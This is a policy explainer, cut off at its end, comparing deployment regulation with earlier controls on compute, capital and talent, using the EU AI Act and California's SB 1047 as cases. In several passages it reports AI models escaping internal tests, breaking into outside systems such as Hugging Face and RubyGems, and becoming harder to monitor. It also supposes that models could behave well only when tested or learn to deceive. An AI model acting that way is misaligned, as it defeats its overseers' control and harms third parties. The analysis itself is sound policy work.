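# Regulating AI deployment or acting earlier: compute, capital, talent and competition as points of control

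## Where rules can act on AI, and the case for acting early

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence at many points, from the purchase of computer chips to the use of a finished system. Most existing rules take effect late, when a company releases, sells or uses an AI system. They forbid certain uses, require tests before a launch, or make someone pay for harm afterwards. Deployment regulation consists of these rules and official review just before release. Upstream measures act earlier, either on the inputs to AI development (computing power, money and skilled people), as a ban on exporting advanced chips does, or on developers' incentives. A central dispute in AI policy is whether deployment regulation can manage the risks of AI by itself or comes too late for some of them.

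The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend heavily on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assume that a training run achieves about 30% of that rate. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold in several laws, would then take 100,000 H100s 39 days. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Leading companies seldom publish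 the number, so larger runs may well have taken place.

### The life of a model

A company needs money before it can build a frontier model. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Governments can regulate capital with tools such as competition law, conditions on investment and disclosure duties for listed companies, though legislators wrote few of them with AI safety in mind.

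The company uses the money to obtain chips, often by renting them. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use data centres owned by cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At this stage a government can restrict chip exports, keep a registry of chips, or require cloud providers to identify their largest customers. The company also hires researchers. Visas and research grants influence where these people work, but as Sastry and colleagues point out, civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them.

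The next stage is training, in which software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while processing vast amounts of text and other data. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A rule at this stage can require developers to report a large training run, or prohibit the run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took the milder approach, requiring developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

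A company's own staff may use a model before any customer sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, treat this internal deployment as a stage with its own risks. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the company may let the model change its code or start training runs. A model that helps design its successor influences what the public will get later, and outsiders see none of this work. Laws can require companies to report to regulators and disclose incidents at this stage, and can protect whistleblowers. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that the reports to regulators cover the model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards and who is in charge. Kwon and Casper compared four regimes that the European Union, California, New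 York and the US Congress had adopted or proposed by the end of 2025, and found gaps in every one. Rules on internal use fall between regulating deployment and acting earlier, because they apply before release but to a finished model.

The next stage is release, for which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate". The company hands over its test results, independent testers examine the model, and eventually a regulator decides whether the model can be released or needs more work. If the company publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone with enough hardware can run it and nobody can recall it. Once customers are using the model, the oldest legal tools apply, including bans on particular applications, anti-discrimination law, fines and suits for damages.

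### Inputs and incentives

The word "upstream" covers two different policies. A government can limit what developers are able to do by controlling inputs such as chips, without which they can't train a model. Or it can leave their abilities unchanged and try to reduce what they gain from haste and secrecy.

The case for changing incentives rests on competition. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and much of the harm from a bad system falls on people who aren't its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this as a market failure. Insurance is one possible remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies a related problem: AI companies share a reputation, so one disaster could devastate the whole industry, and the careless firm would bear only part of the losses.

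Tracking chips and getting competitors to stop hurrying are separate policies, and evidence that one would work is not evidence that the other would. They can even work against each other. Sastry and colleagues expect that a country cut off from advanced chips will try harder to build its own supply chain, and that scrutiny above a FLOP threshold will encourage research into getting the same capability from less compute. Barnett adds that governments that foresee a ban may stockpile chips ahead of it.

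### Hidden copies and outsized harm

Sastry and colleagues assume that any sensible regime will regulate AI deployment, but they also make a case for acting earlier. They argue, for two reasons, that deployment rules alone cannot protect against the most severe risks.

First, regulators cannot reliably find every copy of a model. Training a model takes thousands of chips, but running a copy takes only a few. People can share the weights online, and spies or hackers can steal weights that a company meant to keep private. The thieves may be criminals or hostile states, whom fines do not deter. According to Barnett's paper, the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training already saves many copies. Nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that all copies of a model are gone.

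All this assumes that the weights get out, that a few copies are enough to do serious damage, and that whoever runs them is beyond the reach of the law. These assumptions are false for many harms. For example, an employer whose hiring tool marks down women can hurt many applicants only by using it on many applicants, and they know where they applied. A court can therefore find the employer and doesn't need to track down copies of the tool. Such a tool may also need so little compute that no compute threshold would cover it.

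A second limit, which the paper covers only briefly, is that someone who steals a model does not need to train one. Once a dangerous model exists, a rule about training also comes too late, unless it required the developer to protect the weights. The difficulty of finding copies therefore supports rules on what companies may train and how they must protect it more than it supports merely counting chips.

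Their other reason is that a model can do harm out of proportion to the task it is given. A regulator that watched only sensitive deployments, such as those in power grids, or only very wide ones could miss a single user who obtains the design of a new pathogen or a sophisticated computer virus in one session. Either could then spread far from where the model ran. A future model might also copy itself from network to network. Sastry and colleagues add that such risks could arise, perhaps in a worse form, while only the developer is using the model. That was a forecast when they wrote it, but a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has since made it a practical question.

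The argument here assumes that a model has such capabilities and that nothing further stands between its output and the harm. The second assumption holds better for malicious software, which is ready to use as soon as the model has written it, than for pathogens. A pathogen's design injures nobody until someone makes the organism, and suppliers of synthetic DNA are another place to check. The argument again does not cover the hiring tool, because the tool's harm grows roughly in proportion to its use.

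*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It calls tests before release "necessary but not sufficient", because some dangerous capabilities show up only in use and because an advanced model might recognise a test and behave well during it. This is a good objection to relying on tests before release. But it also weakens the case for deciding earlier, because if testers with the finished model can miss the danger, a regulator with only a training plan knows even less. CFG's answer is to define some systems as too risky to develop at all. That would work, but it would also forbid some harmless systems.

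Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, accept that the argument for acting early has limited reach. Their *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) calls penalties after the fact "likely appropriate" for many of AI's harms, especially those from inappropriate use. It reserves advance control for harm so large that no one could compensate the victims, such as a catastrophe or a threat to national security.

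### Why compute

A government with good reason to act early could still regulate data, methods or people instead of chips. Sastry and colleagues prefer compute on the basis of four properties: whether outsiders can detect an input, whether its holder can exclude others from it, whether it can be measured, and how many suppliers it has. They rated the inputs, and the finished model, as follows.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
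|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the authors' judgements, with no numerical scale behind them, but they rest on concrete reasons. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a large data centre needs permits, power lines and a building the size of several football fields. The owner of a chip can cut off a user by disconnecting it, and while one user occupies the chip another cannot. A published algorithm can't be taken back from its users, and many people can use it at once. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips also come with specifications that an inspector can read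 and add up. Researchers have no such specifications, and the nearest substitutes, such as citation counts, favour older people and certain fields. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build.

The ratings describe hardware, however. A satellite picture of a data centre does not show which model is running there, or whether the machines are doing AI at all. A regulator needs the operator's records to find out, which raises problems of privacy and trade secrets. The table also has no column for capital, which pays for all the other inputs.

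### What has changed since 2024

The manufacturing bottleneck has held. ASML is still the only maker of commercial EUV machines, and Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, anchor their forecast for commercial use of a Chinese equivalent in the late 2030s. TSMC now makes chips at the 2-nanometre generation, while China's most advanced production remains at 7 nanometres. China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, an older type, Li (2026) reported in July in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. It makes about five a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A Chinese start-up has also shown a prototype EUV light source, but experts cited by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains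 wide*, doubt that a viable machine will follow within ten years.

Chip design looks less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips above 90%. Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, counts all the main AI chips by computing capacity and gives Nvidia about 65.5% of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, with Google's own chips a clear second. The two figures measure different markets, so Nvidia's share has fallen less than they suggest, but a rule aimed at Nvidia alone would now miss a large share of new AI computing capacity.

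Ownership of AI compute, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This helps a regulator who wants to deal with only a few companies. But the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the total, so most of the chips in a registry would have been unrelated to frontier models.

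Two technical premises have weakened. When the 2024 paper appeared, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP, but some now exceed that threshold while others remain below it. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate way around training thresholds, because it adds capability without adding to the training compute. Barnett is less alarmed, because a dangerous amount of such computing may also need a large cluster, which inspectors could already be watching.

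### The case for regulating use

Opponents of upstream control, who argued hard against California's 2024 AI bill, hold that the law should deal with what people do with AI. A chemist and a poisoner can get help from the same model and differ only in how they use it. Restrictions on chips or training burden both, and prevent benefits that the technology would have brought. They also give the state, or companies that learn to influence it, power over a resource on which much of the economy depends, and a licence that a large firm can afford may shut out a small one. Opponents also argue that compute is a poor proxy for danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A developer can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation),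 or modify an existing model with typically less than 1% of the original training compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Laws on use cover all of these models, whatever their size, and courts can apply them to harms that have already happened.

Algorithmic progress weakens compute thresholds, but how much depends on what a threshold is meant to do. According to the estimates Barnett collects, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need about 10^25 in two years at the slow end, and about 3×10^22 at the fast end, so any fixed threshold would soon stop covering it. The most capable models may still need the most compute, though, so a threshold that officials revise can continue to cover those models even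 as older capabilities fall below it.

Caps on compute might also slow progress in algorithms, but the research is unsettled. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale, which suggests that caps would slow that progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), however, concluded that only very tight caps would have a dramatic effect.

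### Questions for any measure

A chip ban, a reporting law and a company's own promise to slow down have little in common on the surface. Six questions make them comparable:

- At which stage of a model's life does the measure act, and what could already have gone wrong by then?
- Whom does it bind? A rule may fall on the chip seller, the owner of the data centre, the developer or the customer, and miss a rival abroad.
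- What can an outsider check without taking the company's word for it?
- How would someone evade it, and how expensive would that be?
- What does it cost, counting lost benefits, lost privacy and concentrated power as well as money?
- Does it make developers more or less inclined to hurry, or to conceal what they have built?

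## The EU AI Act: duties that begin at the market

The European Union has gone further than any other government in regulating AI at the point of sale. Its AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It binds any company that supplies an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act follows the pattern of European product safety law, under which a manufacturer may design what it likes but must show that the product is safe before selling it.

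### Sorting systems by use

Most of the Act sorts AI systems by their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, reading the emotions of employees or pupils. It classes a larger group of systems as high-risk. Some of these help to make decisions in sensitive areas, such as hiring, marking exams, judging creditworthiness or policing. Others are safety components in products that European law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and markets or uses it under its own name, must manage its risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. For example, the maker of a hiring tool would have to check it for bias against women before selling it.

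Lighter transparency duties apply to some other systems. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally label it. Almost no duties apply to spam filters.

Most of these duties begin with either "placing on the market" or "putting into service". The first means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not the customer pays. The second means supplying a system for its first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union". A company that builds a high-risk system and keeps it for its own staff can therefore have duties. But because the definition specifies use "in the Union", an American developer whose engineers use a new system only in California has probably not put it into service in Europe.

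Two exemptions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper read this narrowly, as covering a model built to study AI safety but not one that helps a company develop its next commercial product. Article 2(8) is broader and exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly fits a model that breaks out of a laboratory test.

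In 2026 legislators confirmed that they wanted duties to begin at the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, bans from 2 December AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to its preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. Exempting development is reasonable for this harm, since an image generator injures nobody until someone uses it to make such a picture, but it is less reasonable for a model that can attack other people's computers while its developer is still testing it.

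### A separate tier for general-purpose models

Classifying AI systems by use works badly for a model that can write both a poem and a computer virus. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their providers must draw up technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties.

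Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. This duty can arise during training, so it is one of the Act's few upstream measures. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or change the threshold.

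Providers in this class must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. This security duty is directly relevant to the theft of model weights.

### Calculating training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate whether it crosses the line:

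training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights. Tokens are the short pieces of words into which software splits the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations for each parameter.

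Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives 15 trillion tokens as roughly what leading models used at the time. A model trained on that much text crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

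The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many models no longer do. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Using the full 671 billion in the formula gives 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The correct figure, using 37 billion, is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.

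DeepSeek also reported that the base version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the base version of Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as much compute to train. If those results are right, the Act presumes systemic risk in the weaker model but not in the stronger one. The Commission could still designate DeepSeek-V3 as a model with systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice that the presumption had missed it.

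### Why compute is a weakening proxy

Caputo explains that legislators liked the measure because, for several years, developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Bigger pretraining runs gave better models at a fairly predictable rate, and officials could tell who was attempting them. But by early 2025, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text; one estimate puts the world's stock at 300 trillion tokens. Meanwhile, developers were getting large gains from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

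Caputo worried that the Act's wording, which refers to the cumulative compute used in training, would have to be read very broadly to cover such methods. This is less of a problem for the later stages of training, because the preamble also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data. But outsiders can't work out those amounts from a model's published size, so they have to rely on the developer's records.

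Compute used after training is harder to regulate. *Beyond Training* compares the EU threshold with the 2023 American one and emerging British practice, and finds that none of them covers inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. In the paper's example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or tries many answers. The second model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable without more training compute by connecting it to tools and a lasting memory.

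The largest developers are still covered: xAI's Grok 4 used about fifty times the threshold amount of training compute. But the threshold misses efficient models trained with less, and these will matter more if many companies can build capable models without enormous training runs. In principle, the Commission can fill this gap by using its power to designate models. However, Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs some way to decide which models to examine.

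Most proposed replacements keep compute as a first filter and add other measures. One option is to test what models can do and monitor them after release. Another is to combine compute with other sources of capability in a weighted score. Caputo would require more disclosure and have regulators also track data, inference compute and advances in algorithms. Cloud companies could extend identity checks to inference, but checking millions of short automated requests is much harder than checking a customer who books a cluster for months. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy.

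*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Replacing the compute threshold with capability tests would make the rules more accurate, but they would apply later. A regulator can estimate compute before a training run starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model.

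### Models that stay inside the company

The Act is unclear about whether it covers a general-purpose model that its developer has not released. Its definition of general-purpose models excludes those in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But recital 97, part of the preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper infer that most models in serious internal use would be covered, since companies normally connect them to tools and other software.

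The same recital weakens that inference by exempting a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether using a model to write much of the code for its own successor would count as "essential" to a product. Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries of the Act as untested.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also applies before a model reaches the market. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. They must evaluate a model again when its training compute, inference compute or access to tools changes enough. They must also report serious incidents, even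 if the model never goes on sale.

Outsiders can check little of this. Each company defines its own levels of acceptable risk and judges whether a change to a model is big enough to matter. A series of small changes could make a model much more capable without triggering a new assessment. The detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results is due only when the model goes on the market. Until then, as Kwon and Casper point out, the regulator mainly sees a general description of the company's procedures. A developer can therefore delay the detailed report by keeping its best model in-house. Commercial pressure to sell the model probably matters more, but the rules give developers a small incentive to conceal it.

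### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

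Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. By then it had a difficult test case, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed during the summer that models being tested had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, raised the possibility of a recall in "extreme cases".

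Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a report relayed in October by *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

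On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining enforcement powers, the Commission had asked both companies many questions but had announced no formal investigation, fine or recall over these incidents.

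An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers such incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation. Both positions have some basis in the text, since Article 2(8) exempts testing, while Article 55 names development as one of the sources of systemic risk that providers must assess.

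The Commission may not need to win that argument outright, because OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe. It could investigate whether they assessed risks properly and reported incidents. The reporting question looks more concrete. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

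Recalls would do less, because a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another, as Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares. Regulators also cannot recall a model that was never on the market. A fine would still hurt, but officials depend heavily on the company's disclosures to prove a breach. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results itself.

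### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that banned non-consensual intimate images, also delayed a large part of the Act. It came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It delayed the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

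In the preamble, the European Union explains that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much. This is a fair reason, since a company can hardly design a product to an unfinished standard. But the same governments that agreed to the delay were responsible for setting up the authorities. The delay helped companies that had waited to prepare and did little for those that had prepared on time.

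A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A maker of hiring software therefore has an incentive to launch before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes after that.

The Act's earlier bans stayed in place, and the AI Office received its powers over general-purpose models on schedule. The Omnibus even widened the Office's authority over systems that companies build on their own models. The high-risk rules most likely fared worse for administrative reasons. They cover many companies and need detailed standards and working authorities in 27 countries, while the strictest rules for general-purpose models cover a few large developers and need one office in Brussels. Lobbying may have mattered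 as well, and a single case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

The delay is therefore evidence that broad rules requiring a lot of administration are politically fragile, but it doesn't show that all deployment regulation is. Rules that apply earlier in a model's life can be fragile too. President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs lasted less than fifteen months before his successor revoked it. Still, the delay is a problem for those who would regulate only how AI is used, because the rules Europe put off cover hiring and credit, where such regulation should work well.

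## California's two bills: regulate the use or the developer

Most duties under the EU AI Act apply only once a company has something to sell. In 2024 California's legislature tried to regulate earlier with SB 1047, whose first duties would have applied before a developer started training a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it took no account of where people would use the model. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. The debate over the two bills is largely about whether to regulate AI models, their uses or the companies that build them.

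### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a model made by training a covered model further, if this fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the FLOP figures every year from 2027.

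The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would be guilty of a serious crime.

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, and be able to shut it down completely, including the training run. The developer also had to write a safety protocol, with tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail that an outsider could tell whether the developer was following it.

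Before releasing the model or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer also had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and could not go ahead if the risk was "unreasonable". A company can avoid some of the EU's duties by keeping a dangerous model in-house, but it could not have avoided this rule that way.

The bill also required yearly independent audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. One part regulated compute directly, by requiring operators of computing clusters with a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s to identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off that customer's access.

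The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules, for damages as well as penalties. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for a later violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. But developers only had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and courts would have compared their precautions with those of their peers. A careful developer would not have been liable just because a customer used its model to cause such harm.

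### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". His other main objection was that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was "deployed in high-risk environments".

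These complaints call for different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, the state should test models of any size for dangerous abilities, which would still be a rule about models. Only the second complaint supports regulating use, and it exaggerates what the bill required of users. A shop that answered customers' emails with a large model would have had no duties under the bill, though the model's developer might have passed on some of the cost of meeting its own. Newsom did not reject early action in principle, and wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

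Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against the bill, arguing that the law should regulate how people use AI and not how companies develop it. The firm owns stakes in many AI start-ups, which are worth more if they can build and sell without new legal duties. One is World Labs, whose founder, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also vocally opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that World Labs had raised $230 million, and that Newsom wanted Li to lead the group that would design new rules.

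Wiener also has supporters with a stake in AI regulation. His campaign for Congress has benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Pho's (2026) article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### The case for regulating use, and the replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for regulating use in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world slowly because people and organisations take years to adopt a new tool. They would put most defences where the harm would occur. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball shares much of their distrust of early control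 but thinks that regulating use is not enough.

Their arguments work better for some harms than others. Misuse is intentional harm, such as fraud. An accident is an unintended failure, such as a wrong diagnosis. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of its developer or user, who cannot readily stop it.

**Harm depends on context.** Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into revealing a password. The criminal may ask a model to look up public profiles and write a friendly email. A marketing team makes the same requests, and the model cannot tell the two apart. An email filter and the employer's security staff have more context. The argument applies equally to accidents, since only the hospital knows how much its doctors rely on a model's answers.

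Ball replies that if AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day, a law that regulates only uses leaves the police to pursue each one and may require nothing of the developer. So for misuse, the argument for regulating use supports defences near the victim, but doesn't excuse the developer from taking precautions. It fails for loss of control, because there may be no malicious user to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a tendency to deceive people would probably arise in training, and that users could do little to detect or correct it.

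**The same ability can serve good and bad ends.** An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break in, or help the owner repair the flaw first. Keeping that ability out of models would also deprive defenders of it. This is a strong argument against banning abilities, but SB 1047 instead banned using or releasing a model whose risks were unreasonable, and a developer could have reduced those risks with safeguards. The argument is weak for loss of control, because nobody benefits when a model escapes from its developer.

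**Existing law already applies.** Fraud is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses, and banks, hospitals and airlines have regulators who understand those industries. This is the strongest argument when the concern is accidents, but it is weak when the concern is loss of control, because no sector regulator supervises an AI company's internal tests.

New rules on use can also be more burdensome than rules on developers. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, credit or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Europe has delayed its own rules on AI in hiring and credit, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one badly drafted bill.

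**Early rules burden research and protect large firms.** SB 1047 would have directly burdened companies that could spend $100 million on a single model, which most start-ups can't. But it could also have seriously, if indirectly, burdened university researchers and small firms, which depend on open-weight models. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither their models nor modified copies caused critical harm. Because developers cannot supervise copies once they have published the weights, some might have stopped publishing them.

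Ball also fears that a central AI regulator would give every profession that AI threatens, from law to medicine, a single place to lobby for restrictions. He proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Because the plan is voluntary, the developers least worried about lawsuits would have the least reason to join. The argument about cost applies to every kind of harm but is less persuasive as the harm gets worse.

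**Limits on who may build AI are brittle.** Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a policy restricts dangerous technology to a few organizations, a lapse by one of them defeats the whole policy and leaves everyone else unprepared. They prefer to make society more resilient. Better algorithms also soon lower the cost of building an AI with a given ability. Even Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because so many open models are already available.

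When the risk is misuse, this argument gets stronger as the models spread. But SB 1047 did not restrict who could build a model, and early warning is useful even if the ability spreads later. Ball himself expects dangerous new abilities to appear first at the frontier, when society will be least prepared for them. Frontier companies are also likely to be the first to lose control of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, and would rely on ordinary engineering, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting their permissions. But OpenAI, a leading developer, had not applied such controls well enough in 2026, when its models escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face.

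The case for regulating use is convincing for most accidents and much ordinary misuse. It is weaker for misuse that could kill many people before anyone could respond, and regulating use offers very little protection against a developer losing control of an AI system inside its own company.

### Regulating the company

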